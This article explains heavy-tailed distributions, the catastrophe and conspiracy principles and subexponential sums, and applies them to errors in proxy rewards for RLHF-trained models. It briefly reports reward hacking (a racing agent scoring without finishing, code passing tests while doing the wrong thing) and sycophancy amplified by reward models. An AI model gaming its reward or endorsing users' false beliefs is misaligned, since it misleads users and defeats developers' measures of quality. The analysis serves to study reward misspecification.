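# Why a large sum of heavy-tailed variables usually comes from one extreme term, and what this implies for errors in reward

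## Tails, sums and reward errors

Heavy-tailed distributions produce extremely large values far more often than a bell curve would. Incomes, city populations and computer file sizes tend to be heavy-tailed, but human heights are not. Whether the terms of a sum are heavy-tailed changes the most likely explanation for an unusually large total. In machine learning, this affects how far to trust a very high score, because a score is the sum of an output's true quality and the error in scoring it.

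*An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, a set of Caltech lecture slides by Adam Wierman, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of total with a thought experiment. Wierman supposes that he polls a class of fifty students on their heights and their Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. He then asks what made both totals so high.

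If the heights of 50 students add up to 300 feet, the students average six feet. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, so even an all-male class would normally total about 288 feet, some 12 feet less. One student couldn't account for the difference, since even the tallest person on Wierman's slide, at 8 feet 3 inches, would add only two and a half feet to the normal total. Many students must each be a little taller than average, perhaps because the basketball teams take the course.

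Unlike with height, one student could easily account for the whole class's total number of followers, since the largest account on the same slide has 614 million, about six hundred times that total. Wierman's explanation is that one student is a celebrity with around a million followers and the other 49 have about 500 each. Fifty students with 20,500 followers each would produce the same total, but that would require fifty unusual people in one room instead of one. Wierman calls the pattern in the heights the conspiracy principle and the pattern in the followers the catastrophe principle.

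Earthquake deaths show how one extreme event can account for most of a large total. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (2022), Nair, Wierman and Zwart put the worldwide toll for 2010 at 320,627. One earthquake, in Haiti, caused an estimated 316,000 of those deaths.

### The tail function and the exponential test

The tail function of a random quantity Y, written F̄(x) = Pr(Y > x), gives the probability that Y exceeds each number x. If Y is the height of an adult man in feet, F̄(6) is the share of men taller than six feet. Every tail function falls towards zero as x grows, but the tail functions of heights and follower counts fall at different rates.

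The yardstick is exponential decay. Nair and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every rate μ > 0,

lim sup F̄(x) / exp(−μx) = ∞ as x → ∞,

and light-tailed otherwise. (The "lim sup" allows for tails that fall unevenly. For the distributions below, an ordinary limit gives the same verdict.) In words: choose any exponential decay, however slow, and a heavy tail will eventually stand above it by any factor one cares to name.

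A distribution is heavy-tailed only if the ratio in the test grows without bound for every positive rate μ. The exponential distribution fails this condition. Its tail function is exp(−λx) for some rate λ, so the ratio is exp((μ − λ)x), which grows without bound when μ is larger than λ but shrinks to zero when μ is smaller. The exponential distribution is therefore light-tailed. The Pareto distribution meets the condition because its tail falls only as a power of x, and exp(μx) outgrows any power of x.

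| Distribution | Tail function F̄(x) | Heavy or light | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean m, standard deviation σ) | 1 − Φ((x − m)/σ) | Light | Finite |
| Exponential (rate λ) | exp(−λx) | Light | Finite |
| Weibull (shape k, scale b) | exp(−(x/b)^k) | Heavy if k < 1, light if k ≥ 1 | Finite |
| Lognormal (m and σ describe the logarithm) | 1 − Φ((ln x − m)/σ) | Heavy | Finite |
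| Pareto (minimum xₘ, tail index α) | (xₘ/x)^α for x ≥ xₘ | Heavy | Mean finite if α > 1, variance finite if α > 2 |

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. The normal tail shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²), faster than any exponential. A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm, so its tail shrinks roughly as exp(−(ln x)²/2σ²). This tail is heavy because (ln x)² grows more slowly than x. A Weibull tail can be heavy or light, depending on k. At k = 1 the distribution is exponential, and lowering k makes the tail heavier.

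Light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions can look similar near the middle but differ enormously further out. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 30 about once in ten trillion. A Pareto variable with xₘ = 1 and α = 2 exceeds 10 once in a hundred draws and 30 once in nine hundred.

Equivalently, a distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when the expected value of exp(sY) is infinite for every s > 0. A heavy tail makes this expected value infinite because the draws above x contribute at least exp(sx) · F̄(x) to it, and that product has no upper bound as x increases.

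None of this requires an infinite mean or variance. The variance depends on the average of Y², a power of Y, while the test for a heavy tail involves an exponential. The tails of the lognormal and the Weibull with k < 1 fall faster than every power but more slowly than every exponential, so both distributions are heavy-tailed even though all their moments (the averages of Y, Y², Y³ and so on) are finite. As α drops, more of the Pareto's moments become infinite, starting with the higher ones. Nair and colleagues give stock returns as a case in between, with a finite variance and an infinite fourth moment, which puts α between 2 and 4. A modest, stable variance is therefore no evidence that a quantity has a light tail.

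The product of light-tailed variables can also be heavy-tailed. Wierman multiplies two independent exponential variables, each with rate μ. The product exceeds x whenever both factors exceed √x, which has probability exp(−2μ√x), so its tail is at least as heavy as that of a Weibull with k = 1/2, which is heavy-tailed. Quantities that grow by repeated multiplication tend towards the lognormal, another heavy-tailed distribution, because their logarithms grow by addition and sums of many independent terms tend towards the normal.

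The definition concerns only the right tail, which contains the large positive values. This is the tail that matters for scores, because selecting by score means looking for high ones.

### A score as value plus error

Developers of AI systems can seldom measure directly what they want, so they optimise a number that stands in for it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call this number the proxy reward U and write V for the true value, meaning what the designer actually wants. The error is the difference, X = U − V, and so

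U = V + X.

One cited example is an AI agent that learned to play a racing video game and scored highly without completing the course. Its score was U. If the designers wanted it to finish the race, V was low and X made up nearly all of the score.

Taken alone, the equation is bookkeeping and holds for any score whatever. It becomes informative once V and X have distributions. Let a language model write many answers to a question: the true value varies from answer to answer, the error varies too, and each has a tail function. (A model with a limited output length has only finitely many possible answers, so strictly speaking neither tail can be heavy. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.)

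For language models, a common source of U is a reward model, a second model that developers fit to human judgements. The overall method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025) describes its basic steps in a book of that name. A developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. People then compare its answers, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer samples more answers, scores them with the reward model and trains the language model to favour those that score well. This stage usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from where it began. The developer can also skip this last stage, sample a batch of answers and keep the one with the highest score. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

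The fitting step shows where errors can enter. Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, since people find this easier than giving marks on a scale. The reward model assigns each answer a number r. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the widely used Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

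Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every answer's score would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Writing U = V + X assumes that score and value share a common scale.

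The formula also flattens when one answer's score is far ahead of the other's. It predicts that raters will prefer the better answer 99.3% of the time at a lead of 5, and 99.995% of the time at a lead of 10. In either case, a hundred comparisons could easily produce no upsets. Human choices therefore give only a rough estimate of the scores of outstanding answers, which are the answers optimisation selects for.

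Raters' choices are also imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that raters work under time pressure and with instructions that may be ambiguous, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Some of these faults cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that raters favour longer answers and answers that match the user's existing beliefs, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data. The length bias is hard to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. In one study the paper cites, two methods for weakening the link between reward and length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

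Shapira and colleagues trace how raters' preferences can lead to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. If raters lean towards agreement in a particular way, which the paper defines, the fitted reward will on average score agreement above correction. Optimising against that reward then amplifies the existing bias, so the model agrees more often. In their experiments, answers that endorsed the user's false belief earned more reward on average than answers that corrected it on a substantial share of benchmark prompts.

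Replacing the raters with an automatic check, such as a test suite for code, removes the raters' biases but still allows other errors. A program that passes the tests but does the wrong thing has a high U and a low V, like the racing agent.

This evidence shows that reward models have errors and that some of them lean in a consistent direction. It is much weaker evidence of how large the largest errors get. A bias toward length or agreement could moderately raise the scores of many answers, which would make the errors resemble the students' heights. They would resemble follower counts only if a few rare answers were enormously overrated. Averages can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters because, according to Shapira and colleagues, a small number of answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the effect that the average gap would predict under strong optimisation.

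### Was it the value or the error?

Suppose one answer among many thousands receives an extremely high score. The answer may be superb, the reward model may have badly overrated it, or it may be both fairly good and somewhat overrated. The first two cases are like the celebrity example, and the third is like the basketball teams.

Citing a 2013 blog post by Wierman, Kwa and colleagues write that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two equally large ones. In their case, the two variables are V and X, and their sum is the proxy reward.

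Value and error don't quite match the follower counts in Wierman's example. The counts for his fifty students all come from the same distribution, and any of the students could be the celebrity. Value and error come from different distributions, and they may not be independent, since whatever makes an answer good may also affect the size of the error in its reward. Even when one term supplies nearly all of an extreme score, the principle doesn't determine which one.

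Statisticians studied that question long before reward models existed, for measurements that combine a signal with noise. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024), an essay on how to interpret extreme readings, traces one line of this work to a 2012 review by Anthony O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi. The interpretation depends on how fast the tail of the signal falls relative to the tail of the noise. If both tails are heavy, an extreme reading can leave two separate peaks of probability, one where the signal was large and one where the noise was. If the noise has the fatter tail, a sufficiently extreme reading should be rejected as an outlier. With V as the signal and X as the noise, a high enough score would then be strong evidence of a large error and almost no evidence of a good answer.

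## Why one term makes the sum large

The sum of two independent quantities can exceed 100 because one of them exceeds 100, or because both exceed 50. Take two Pareto variables that each exceed x with probability x⁻². Each exceeds 100 once in 10,000 draws, so the chance that at least one does is about 2 in 10,000. Each exceeds 50 once in 2,500 draws, so the chance that both do is 1 in 6.25 million. It is therefore about 1,250 times more likely that at least one variable exceeds 100 than that both exceed 50.

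The comparison goes the other way for normal variables. If two independent normal variables each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that both exceed 5, which makes their sum exceed 10, is about five billion times the chance that either exceeds 10.

In both examples, two terms can together make the sum large if each exceeds half the threshold, but the chance that both do is the product of two small probabilities. Halving the threshold makes a Pareto draw only four times likelier to exceed it, which is too little to offset the multiplication. A normal draw is about 38 quadrillion times likelier to exceed 5 than to exceed 10, which is more than enough.

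These comparisons leave out other ways to reach a large total, such as 80 plus 30. Nair and colleagues account for every way by comparing the sum with its largest term.

### The largest term

Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be independent draws from one distribution with tail function F̄. Write Sₙ for their sum and Mₙ for the largest of them. The largest draw stays at or below t only if all n draws do, which has probability (1 − F̄(t))ⁿ. Therefore

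Pr(Mₙ > t) = 1 − (1 − F̄(t))ⁿ = nF̄(t) − ½n(n − 1)F̄(t)² + …

As t grows, F̄(t) shrinks towards zero and its higher powers shrink much faster, so only the first term matters:

Pr(Mₙ > t) ~ nF̄(t).

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as t → ∞. So the largest of n draws exceeds a high threshold t about n times as often as a single draw does. If each of 50 draws has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding t, the exact probability for the largest is 0.4988% and the approximation gives 0.5%. The two differ slightly because nF̄(t) counts a case more than once when several draws exceed t.

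This step doesn't depend on the type of tail. It holds for both normal and Pareto variables, so it can't by itself explain why their sums behave differently.

### The catastrophe principle

If none of the terms is negative, the sum is at least as large as its largest term. Sₙ therefore exceeds t at least as often as Mₙ does, and for large t the probability Pr(Sₙ > t) can't be much below nF̄(t). A distribution is subexponential if, for large t, the probability is no higher than this either:

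Pr(Sₙ > t) ~ nF̄(t) for every n ≥ 2.

The sum and the largest term then exceed t about equally often:

Pr(Sₙ > t) ~ Pr(Mₙ > t).

Nair and colleagues call this the catastrophe principle. The converse also holds, because the largest of n draws follows the nF̄(t) rule for every distribution. A distribution of non-negative values therefore satisfies the principle exactly when it is subexponential. It is enough to check sums of two terms, because a distribution that satisfies the principle for n = 2 satisfies it for every larger n.

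The principle is easier to interpret as a conditional probability. For non-negative terms, every case in which Mₙ exceeds t is also a case in which Sₙ does, so

Pr(Mₙ > t | Sₙ > t) = Pr(Mₙ > t) / Pr(Sₙ > t) → 1.

When a sum exceeds a very high threshold t, one term almost certainly exceeds t by itself. A second term very rarely does too, because the probability that two particular terms both exceed t is F̄(t)², which is much smaller than F̄(t), the probability that one particular term does.

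When the sum is very large, the terms other than the largest still look like ordinary draws. Nair and colleagues show that every subexponential tail satisfies F̄(t − y) / F̄(t) → 1 as t grows, for any fixed y. In the Pareto example, a draw is only 2% more likely to exceed 99 than to exceed 100. Increasing another term by 1 therefore hardly improves the chance of the sum reaching 100, so a very large sum gives almost no information about the other terms. For an exponential variable with mean 1, a draw is 2.7 times as likely to exceed 99 as to exceed 100, so the same increase makes the sum much more likely to reach 100.

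If the true value and the error in a proxy reward had the same heavy-tailed distribution, an extreme score would usually combine one extreme component with one ordinary component. By symmetry, the extreme component would be the error half the time.

It remains to show that particular distributions are subexponential. For the Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the proof is short. Choose a small fraction δ. If Y₁ + Y₂ exceeds t, then either one of the terms exceeds (1 − δ)t or both exceed δt. Hence

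Pr(S₂ > t) ≤ 2F̄((1 − δ)t) + F̄(δt)².

Dividing by F̄(t) = t^(−α) turns the right-hand side into

2(1 − δ)^(−α) + δ^(−2α) · t^(−α).

For any fixed δ, the second part goes to zero as t grows, and a small enough δ brings the first part as close to 2 as we like. So for large t, the sum exceeds t at most about twice as often as a single draw does. It also exceeds t at least about twice as often, because the larger of the two draws does.

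The lognormal and the Weibull with k < 1 need a different method, because their tails fall faster than any power of x. Nair and colleagues use a condition due to Pitman, which involves the hazard rate q(x) = f(x) / F̄(x), where f is the probability density. If Y is the lifetime of a machine, q(x) measures how likely the machine is to fail just after age x, given that it has lasted that long. The distribution is subexponential if the hazard rate eventually decreases to zero and the integral of exp(x·q(x))·f(x) over all x is finite. For the Weibull, this integral equals 1/(1 − k) when k < 1 and is infinite when k = 1.

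Almost all heavy-tailed distributions in common use are subexponential, though mathematicians can construct exceptions. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) calls this property "black swan dominance" and concludes that it is all that matters for how sums behave, even though researchers often argue over whether some data follow a power law or a lognormal. The exact distribution still affects how large a total must be before the principle becomes a good approximation.

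### The conspiracy principle

For light tails, routes involving several fairly large terms can account for most large totals. Two exponential variables with mean 1 show how. Their sum exceeds t if Y₁ alone does, which has probability e⁻ᵗ. Otherwise Y₁ takes some value x below t, and Y₂ must exceed t − x. The density of the first event is e⁻ˣ and the probability of the second is e^(−(t − x)), so their product is e⁻ᵗ whatever x is. Adding up these products for all x between 0 and t gives t·e⁻ᵗ, and so

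Pr(S₂ > t) = (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ.

The larger term exceeds t with probability close to 2e⁻ᵗ. So when the total exceeds t, one term exceeds t by itself in about 2/(1 + t) of cases. This share is 2/21, or 9.5%, at t = 20, and it falls towards zero as t grows.

Nair and colleagues say that a distribution obeys the conspiracy principle if Pr(Mₙ > t) / Pr(Sₙ > t) → 0, whereas under the catastrophe principle this ratio tends to 1. All the common light-tailed distributions obey the conspiracy principle.

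The exact formulas for two terms give these shares of large totals in which one term exceeded the threshold by itself:

| Threshold t | Pareto, tail x⁻² | Exponential, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 18% |
| 20 | 81% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 96% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

The catastrophe principle becomes more accurate as the threshold rises. The sum of two of these Pareto variables averages 4. Among totals above 10, a third had no single term above 10. Among totals above 100, only 4% had no single term above 100, and in most of those cases one term fell just short and an ordinary second term made up the difference. The larger term exceeded 90 in 99.7% of the cases where the total exceeded 100.

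When two independent standard normal variables sum to more than 10, the probability that either one exceeds 10 by itself is less than one in fifty billion.

### How a fixed total divides

A simple property of the density explains why the two kinds of tail behave so differently. Fix the total of two independent terms at exactly t. If one term is x, the other must be t − x, and the relative likelihood of this division is

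f(x) · f(t − x).

Let h(x) = −log f(x), which is small for common values and large for rare ones. The most likely way to split t into x and t − x is the one that minimizes h(x) + h(t − x).

If h is convex, its graph curves upwards and the equal split is the most likely. For the standard normal, h(x) is x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constants, the sum of h is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 when a total of 10 is split into 5 and 5, and 50 + 0 = 50 when it is split into 10 and 0. The difference of 25 makes the equal split e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely.

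If h is concave, its graph flattens as x increases, so making a large value larger adds little to h. This makes the equal split the least likely division, and the most likely ones put almost all of the total in one term. For the Pareto with tail x⁻², h(x) is 3 ln x plus a constant. Leaving out the constants, the two values of h add up to 23.5 when a total of 100 is divided into 50 and 50, and to 13.8 when it is divided into 99 and 1, so the second division is about 16,000 times as likely.

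The exponential lies on the boundary. Its h is a straight line, so every division of the total is equally likely.

For many distributions, h is concave only at large values. A lognormal density, for example, falls to zero as x approaches zero. A large sum of two lognormal variables is therefore most likely to consist of a huge term and an ordinary one, rather than a huge term and one near zero.

Nair and colleagues illustrate both shapes with two Weibull variables, each with mean 1, whose sum is fixed at 10, five times its average. When the Weibull shape parameter is 2, the density of the first term has a single peak at 5. A split of 4 and 6 is about a fifth as likely as 5 and 5, and a split of 1 and 9 is more than 200 billion times less likely than 5 and 5. When the parameter is 0.5, the density is lowest in the middle and rises steeply at both ends. A split of 1 and 9 is then over three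 times as likely as 5 and 5, and a split of 0.1 and 9.9 is about 21 times as likely.

According to the book, one of the heavy-tailed terms contributes almost the whole sum "with high probability". This slightly overstates the effect at a total of 10. Integrating the density shows that the larger term supplies at least nine-tenths of that total in about two-thirds of cases, compared with one-fifth for exponential terms. For heavy-tailed terms, this proportion rises towards 1 as the total grows.

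Wierman repeats the exercise with twenty Weibull variables that add up to 200. With a shape of 2, each would be close to 10, ten times its usual size. With a shape of 0.5, one term would supply most of the 200 and the other nineteen would be close to their usual size. Exponential variables again fall in between, with the largest of the twenty averaging 36.

The same formula applies to a score of known size, with the densities of the true value V and the error X in place of the original two. It then gives the relative likelihood of each combination of V and X that could have produced the score. When both tails are heavy, this likelihood can have the two peaks that *Too Much Good News is Bad News* describes.

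Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, extend the convex case to any fixed number of terms. They prove that if h is convex and meets some technical conditions on how fast its curvature changes, then n terms with a very large sum t are each close to t/n. They call this equal sharing "democratic". The terms scatter around t/n by roughly 1/√h″(t/n), where h″ is the second derivative of h, so they are closer together when h curves more strongly. For example, if two standard normal variables sum to 10, each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

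Frisch and Sornette also explain why convexity is needed. Statisticians had long known that a few large terms dominate sums of variables with infinite variance, for which the usual central limit theorem fails. Frisch and Sornette point out that when the total is extreme, a single term dominates for a power law with any tail index. They add that equal sharing also breaks down for some distributions whose moments are all finite, as the concave shape of h would suggest.

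Their result also applies to products, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If those logarithms have a convex h, the factors of a very large product must all be of similar size. For instance, when the heavy-tailed product of two exponential variables takes a huge value x, both factors are usually near √x. In a sum of many such products, one product would dominate an extreme total, although its two factors would have contributed about equally to it.

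### Why light-tailed terms share equally

The conspiracy principle requires only that a single term rarely exceeds t by itself. It leaves open how evenly the terms share the total. The exponential obeys the principle without any tendency towards equal shares: Nair and colleagues set as an exercise the proof that, for any fraction δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(Y₁ > δt | S₂ > t) → 1 − δ.

Y₁ therefore exceeds 90% of the threshold in about 10% of cases, and so does Y₂.

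For a Weibull with shape k > 1, the book proves a stronger result. For any δ between ½ and 1, the probability that Y₁ exceeds δt, given that the sum exceeds t, tends to zero as t grows. So when the total is very large, either term rarely contributes much more than half of it.

The proof compares the exponents of different routes to a large sum. Write the tail function as exp(−λxᵏ). One way for the sum to exceed t is for both terms to exceed t/2, so

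Pr(S₂ > t) ≥ exp(−2λ(t/2)ᵏ) = exp(−2^(1−k) · λtᵏ).

Since k is greater than 1, the factor 2^(1−k) is less than 1. The probability that Y₁ alone exceeds t is exp(−λtᵏ), which therefore becomes negligible beside this lower bound as t grows.

Y₁ could also fall between δt and t, with Y₂ making up the difference. If Y₁ = ut, the exponent for the pair is

−λtᵏ · [uᵏ + (1 − u)ᵏ].

The bracket is smallest for an equal split, u = ½, where it equals 2^(1−k), and it increases as u moves towards 1. For every u above δ, it therefore exceeds this minimum by at least some fixed amount. The exponent multiplies that amount by tᵏ, so the combined contribution of all the lopsided divisions also becomes negligible as t grows.

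In the example with shape 2 and mean 1, the bounds in this proof are already tight for modest sums. When the sum exceeds 10, the chance that Y₁ exceeds 8 is less than 6 in 100,000.

### Deaths from earthquakes

Nair and colleagues give the examples of 2010, when the Haiti earthquake caused almost 99% of earthquake deaths worldwide, and 2011, when the earthquake off Tōhoku in Japan caused an estimated 20,896 of the 22,053 deaths, or 95%. The total for 2010 was more than fourteen times that for 2011, but in each year one earthquake caused nearly all the deaths.

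Nair and colleagues chose these two years to illustrate the principle, so the years don't test it. A test would need data from many years to see whether the deadliest earthquake accounts for a larger share of deaths when the annual total is higher.

The number of earthquakes also varies from year to year, whereas the derivation above assumes a fixed number of terms. Nair and colleagues prove a version for a random number of terms N. If the terms are subexponential and N is light-tailed and independent of them, then

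Pr(Y₁ + … + Y_N > t) ~ E[N] · F̄(t),

where E[N] is the average of N. Doubling the average number of events would double the chance of an extreme total, but a single event would still be the usual cause. The theorem doesn't strictly cover earthquakes, because the book describes their annual number as heavy-tailed too. It would fit an insurer whose number of claims varies moderately while the size of each claim is heavy-tailed.

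### Origins and a confusing name

V. P. Chistyakov introduced subexponential distributions in 1964. Their first use was in studying branching processes, models of populations whose members each leave a random number of offspring. Researchers in insurance and queueing theory later adopted them because one giant claim can ruin an insurer and one giant job can hold up a queue. The study of extreme sums of light-tailed variables is older. Harald Cramér proved its central theorem in 1938 while working on an insurance problem.

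AI researchers learned the names "catastrophe principle" and "conspiracy principle" through Wierman's teaching. In June 2013, Nair and colleagues published *The Fundamentals of Heavy-tails*, a tutorial for computer systems researchers. Wierman then discussed the two principles in a series of blog posts, *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, which began in 2013 and reached its third part in January 2014. The third chapter of the 2022 book has the same title as the series.

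Machine-learning papers often use "sub-exponential" for almost the opposite property. In that usage, a variable Y is sub-exponential if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential, for example if

Pr(|Y| > x) ≤ 2exp(−cx) for some c > 0 and all x ≥ 0.

Normal and exponential variables are sub-exponential in the machine-learning sense, but Pareto and lognormal variables are not. Chistyakov's definition includes Pareto and lognormal variables and excludes the other two. Authors write both terms with and without the hyphen, so the spelling doesn't show which meaning is intended. A guarantee about reward errors that assumes "sub-exponential noise" in the machine-learning sense excludes every error distribution that obeys the catastrophe principle.

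## When the principle holds and when it fails

The catastrophe principle concerns totals that are unusually large for their number of terms. In an ordinary total, the largest term's share depends on the tail index α and can be small even when the distribution satisfies the principle. For example, the Pareto distribution with tail x⁻² satisfies it, but 10,000 draws from that distribution add up to 20,000 on average, and the largest draw averages about 177, which is less than 1% of a typical total.

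### Typical totals

In 1980 G. L. O'Brien proved that, for non-negative terms, the largest term's share of the sum tends to zero as n grows if and only if the mean is finite. Downey and Wright (1994) showed that the average share is close to E[Mₙ]/E[Sₙ] for large n if the variance is finite or the tail follows a power law with an index above 1. For the Pareto with α = 2, this ratio is about 0.89/√n, which gives 9% for a hundred terms and 0.9% for ten thousand. A heavier tail slows the decline. With α = 1.5, the largest of ten thousand terms still averages about 4% of the total.

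If α is below 1, the mean is infinite and the largest term keeps a sizeable share however many terms there are. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, cites a limit that N. H. Bingham and J. L. Teugels published in 1981:

E[Sₙ/Mₙ] → 1/(1 − α) as n → ∞.

A short calculation confirms it for the Pareto with minimum 1. Suppose the largest term equals m. For large m, each of the other terms averages close to α/(1 − α) · m · F̄(m), so together they average about α/(1 − α) · m · nF̄(m). Here nF̄(m) is the expected number of values above m in a fresh set of n draws, and it averages about 1 when m is the largest of n draws. The other terms therefore add up to α/(1 − α) times the largest one on average, and adding the largest itself gives 1/(1 − α).

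With α = 0.5, the sum is on average twice its largest term, and with α = 0.9, ten times. The largest term's share of the sum varies from one set of draws to the next, however many terms the sum has. For α = 0.5, Nguyen's formula for the distribution of this share implies an average of about 63%. Nguyen also proves that the largest term's contribution falls steadily as α rises.

When the tail index is between 1 and 2, the principle holds only in part. The mean is finite, so the largest term becomes a negligible share of the total as the number of terms grows. But the variance is infinite, and the total still typically differs from its expected value by about as much as the largest term. A single draw can therefore explain why two typical totals differ, even though it contributes very little to either.

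### The single big jump theorem

The catastrophe principle fixes the number of terms and lets the threshold grow. With many terms of mean μ, the total is already near nμ without anything unusual happening, so a large total has to mean one well above nμ. The single big jump theorem covers this case. It applies to regularly varying tails, which have the form F̄(x) = L(x) · x^(−α), where L changes so slowly that L(cx)/L(x) → 1 for every c > 0. For the Pareto, L is constant. If α > 1 and a > μ, then

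Pr(Sₙ > an) ~ n · F̄((a − μ)n) as n → ∞.

In *Heavy tails*, Zwart credits the theorem to A. Nagaev, who proved it in 1969. The right-hand side is the chance that one of the n terms exceeds (a − μ)n. That term has to supply only the excess over the average, because the other terms still add up to about μn.

Consider 1,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 3. Their total has a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 27. By the theorem, the total exceeds 2,000 about once in 125,000 tries. For a normal variable with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability would be around 10⁻⁷⁴. When the total does exceed 2,000, one draw is typically above 500 and the other 999 add up to about 1,500. That draw accounts for nearly all of the excess over the mean but may be only a quarter of the total.

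Nair and colleagues prove the theorem with matching lower and upper bounds. They first subtract the mean from every term, so that μ = 0. For the lower bound, they choose δ slightly larger than a. The sum exceeds the threshold an if one term exceeds δn and the others add up to more than −(δ − a)n. By the law of large numbers, the second condition is almost certain to hold when n is large. Any of the n terms can be the one that exceeds δn, and it is much rarer for two to do so at once, so the probability that the sum exceeds the threshold is at least about nF̄(δn). As δ decreases towards a, this bound approaches nF̄(an).

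Proving the upper bound requires showing that large sums are unlikely without a large jump. If no term exceeds τ·n, for some small τ, then by Prokhorov's inequality for terms bounded above, the probability that the sum exceeds a·n shrinks at least as fast as n^(−a/(2τ)). The probability of a single large jump shrinks only about as fast as n^(1−α), so for small enough τ, large sums without a large jump are negligible by comparison. If the largest term lies between τ·n and slightly less than a·n, the remaining terms must supply a fixed fraction of n, which the law of large numbers makes unlikely. This argument needs a finite variance, and the case 1 < α ≤ 2 requires a more careful one.

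Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove that, in the limit, conditioning on a large sum changes the distribution of only the largest term and leaves the others independent. The largest term's distribution depends on how precisely the sum is known. If the total in the example is known to be almost exactly 2,000, the largest draw must offset the random variation in the sum of the others, which has a standard deviation of about 27, so it lies within a few standard deviations of 500. If the total is known only to exceed 2,000, the largest draw is above about 630 half the time.

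The theorem doesn't extend to every subexponential distribution. It requires that variation in the sum of the other terms, which is proportional to √n, hardly affect the chance of a big enough jump. Lowering a threshold of 10,000 by its square root, 100, makes a Pareto variable with α = 3 only 3% more likely to exceed it, but makes a Weibull variable with k = 0.7 and scale 1 about 80 times as likely to. In the Weibull case, one jump still supplies most of a large excess, but the formula understates how often such an excess occurs. Weibull distributions with k below ½ don't have this problem.

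### From many small causes to one large one

The theorem applies to totals that exceed their average by an amount proportional to n. When the variance is finite, totals typically deviate from their average by only about √n, and the central limit theorem explains these deviations as the combined effect of many small terms. For deviations somewhere between these two sizes, the usual cause changes from many small terms to one extreme term.

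Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, locate the change with a 1979 result by S. V. Nagaev. For terms with mean 0, variance 1 and a power-law tail with α > 2, and for x of at least √n,

Pr(Sₙ > x) ≈ [1 − Φ(x/√n)] + nF̄(x).

The bracket is the probability of reaching x through many small deviations, and nF̄(x) is the probability of reaching it through one jump. The bracket shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2n). Near x = √n, the jump term is about n^(1−α/2), and it falls only slowly from there. Setting the two equal gives the crossover, to a first approximation:

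x ≈ √((α − 2) · n · ln n).

For n = 1,000 and α = 3, the crossover is at about 83, which is 2.6 times the sum's standard deviation of √1,000, or 31.6. Smaller excesses usually come from many terms together and larger ones from a single extreme term, but both causes are common near the crossover.

The approximation leaves out slowly changing factors. The table compares it with the point where the two parts of Nagaev's formula are equal, for 1,000 Pareto draws with their mean subtracted.

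| Index α | First approximation (standard deviations) | Two parts equal (standard deviations) | How often a sum exceeds that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | About 1 in 70 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | About 1 in 240 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | About 1 in 90,000 |

With α = 5, several thousand such sums would probably look normally distributed. An error that builds up over the many steps of a long task might look the same way in thousands of trials, even though its most extreme values could each come from one bad step.

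The crossover moves outwards slowly as the number of terms grows. For a million terms with α = 3, the first approximation gives a crossover at 3.7 standard deviations. When α is below 2, there is no crossover. Berger and colleagues explain that every deviation much larger than the typical one then comes from a single jump.

### Exceptions to the two principles

Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential. A simple example is a coin-tossing game that pays 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its tail shrinks roughly as 1/x, but in steps, halving at each power of two. If you play the game twice, the total exceeds 1,024 exactly when at least one payment is 1,024 or more. In about half of those cases the larger payment is exactly 1,024, so it doesn't exceed the threshold by itself. The ratio in the catastrophe principle therefore tends to ½ instead of 1 as the threshold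 rises through the powers of two. This failure is mostly technical, because one payment still makes up almost all of a very large total.

Nair and colleagues describe how to build worse cases, which they call "rather pathological", in which the tail alternates forever between long flat stretches and steep drops. The tail is heavy because the flat stretches keep lifting it above every exponential, but during the drops a small contribution from another term can make a large total much more likely.

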